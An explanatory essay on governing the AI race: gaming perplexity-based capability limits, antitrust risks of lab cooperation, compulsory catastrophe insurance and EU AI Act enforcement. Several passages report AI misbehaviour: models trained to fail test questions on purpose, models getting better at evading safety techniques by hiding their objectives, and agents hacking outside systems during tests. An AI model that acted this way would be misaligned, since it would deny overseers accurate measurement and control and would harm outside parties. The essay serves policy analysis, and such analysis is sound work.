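perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, which means it would be about as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

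On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

It is easy to think of a way to cheat. Suppose the limit forbids a perplexity below 5, and a lab has a model that scores 4. The lab could cut every probability the model gives by a fifth and spread the removed probability evenly across the vocabulary. This would raise the perplexity to about 5, but the model would still rank the possible next words in the same order, so it could write the same answers. Testers with full access to the model could undo the change, but only if they knew that the lab had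 given them the model it actually uses.

A lab could also get round the limit without cheating. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or running a business without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab close to the limit could put most of its computing power into this kind of training. Its models would keep getting more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

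Measuring capability with many tests, as Epoch's index does, would miss less of what a model can do. But a capability limit would give labs a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, the opposite of their incentive on Arena, and they could do this by training the models to fail some questions on purpose. The labs could instead agree to limit how much computing power they use for training. Data centres are hard to hide, but labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, so they would have to keep lowering the limit.

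### Could cooperation break the law?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree to sell less can charge more. An agreement between labs to hold back better models might look like an agreement to sell less, even if its purpose is safety.

The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Felstead lists several kinds of cooperation, including testing each other's models, reporting near misses to each other, and pausing together if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which didn't restrict what either could sell. A joint pause would restrict sales, and limits on output are among the main antitrust problems Felstead discusses. So the cooperation that would do most to slow the race also carries some of the greatest legal risk.

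The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The subscribers may find an agreement hard to prove, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. But Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can discourage labs from cooperating even when their fears aren't well founded.

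Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, since sharing test results carries less legal risk under existing law than agreeing on a pause.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect a cartel. The leading labs might say they were delaying a cheap new model for safety when they really wanted to keep prices up. Guidance avoids this by explaining which agreements regulators would accept, and Anthropic asked for such guidance as early as 2024. But it wouldn't stop customers from bringing private lawsuits like the subscribers' case.

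Existing law gives labs some room to cooperate. Gan points out that American courts judge certain research ventures and standard-setting projects by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the damage to competition. A shared standard for safety tests should fare better than a deal on prices or release dates. Even so, the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Labs would face much less legal risk if a government set the limit, because obeying a law doesn't require an agreement with competitors.

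### Making labs pay for the harm they cause

A government could make labs pay for accidents instead of telling them what to do. In the original example, a careful lab is worth 100 and a rushing lab is worth 164 on average, but rushing has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders 2,000. If the lab had to pay that cost in full, rushing would be worth only 64 on average, and the lab would choose to be careful.

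But the accident also leaves the lab worth nothing. The victims could win in court and still collect nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't change the lab's choice. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by making the lab pay before anything goes wrong. To break even on a policy that covers the full 2,000, an insurer would have to charge a rushing lab 100 and a careful one nothing. Rushing would then be worth only 64, so the lab would be careful. Insurance also makes safeguards more valuable to the lab. The lab would now pay up to 104 for a safeguard that prevented the accident, rather than 4, because the safeguard would also save it the premium of 100.

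Insurance discourages rushing only if insurers can tell which labs are doing it. If they charged every lab the same premium, rushing would still be more profitable than taking care. Insurance can even make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge riskier ones more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover anyone who skips basic precautions. Some have also paid for safety research. But others have set premiums too low to win customers, or have encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

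Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the company's wish to keep its customers does little to prevent that harm. But ordinary insurance policies usually exclude catastrophes, so Trout thinks a government would have to require this cover.

In Trout's preferred version, one specialised insurer would cover a few major AI companies for catastrophes only. With no competitors, it wouldn't have to lower its standards to keep customers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. One lab's accident would then cost its rivals money, so they would have a reason to insist that it be careful. The law would also stop a lab from insuring itself through a company it owns, since it would be paying premiums to itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, though the company didn't fund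 the research.

Insurance is much less effective when the possible losses are too large for insurers to cover. In the example, the lab chooses care only if its insurance covers more than 1,280 of the 2,000 in damage, because a smaller policy would cost a rushing lab less than the 64 it gains by rushing. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers could cover only the first few billion dollars, labs would have little extra reason to prevent larger losses.

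A lab's own wealth might not fill the gap either. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion in November 2026, but the accident that led to the claims could also destroy much of that value, and nobody could make a claim after a disaster that killed everyone.

Insurers would also struggle to set the premium, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from and the models may be getting harder to judge. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended.

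### What European regulators can do

Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce the dangers and report on them. The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and restrict their sale since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

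The largest possible fine would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year. In the earlier example, losing first place cost shareholders $12 billion. A lab that cared only about its valuation might therefore risk the fine to stay ahead. Losing the right to sell in Europe would probably cost it far more than the fine, so the power to restrict sales is the stronger threat.

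The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents hacked outside systems during tests. But according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a lab could be free to take risks with a model until it goes on the market, even though such tests have already affected outsiders.

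### Who is bound, and who would notice?

These measures differ in whom they bind, how anyone would find out about a breach, and what labs outside them stand to gain.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How a breach could come to light | Do labs outside it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise only | Auditors, board committees, incident reports | A little, by avoiding the cost of the checks |
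| Agreed capability limit | Labs that join | Tests on the agreed yardstick | Yes, they could overtake labs waiting at the limit |
| Compulsory insurance | Labs under that country's law | Insurers' inspections, claims after accidents | Yes, by avoiding premiums |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer their models in the EU | Companies' reports, the Commission's own evaluations | Only in markets outside the EU |

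How much outsiders gain depends on whether a rule adds a fixed delay or slows progress. Suppose the best lab outside a rule is eight months behind the labs that follow it. If the rule adds two months of testing before every release, the outsider is six months behind from then on. If the rule halves the members' rate of progress, the outsider catches up after 16 months. Catching up might take longer, because trailing labs learn from the leaders' work and may slow down when the leaders do. A few leading labs could follow a testing rule without losing their lead, but a rule that slows progress would eventually have to cover nearly every capable lab, including those in China.

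A testing rule is also easier to check than a limit on the pace of research. An auditor needs only a few dates to work out how long the testing lasted, but would have to know what the lab's chips were doing every day to check the pace of its research. Under a research limit, a lab could also keep a breakthrough secret and use it to get ahead.

Labs would not willingly show their rivals how they use their computing power, but they might show an independent auditor who had to keep the details secret. The six companies that signed the accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, though only to check their safety controls.
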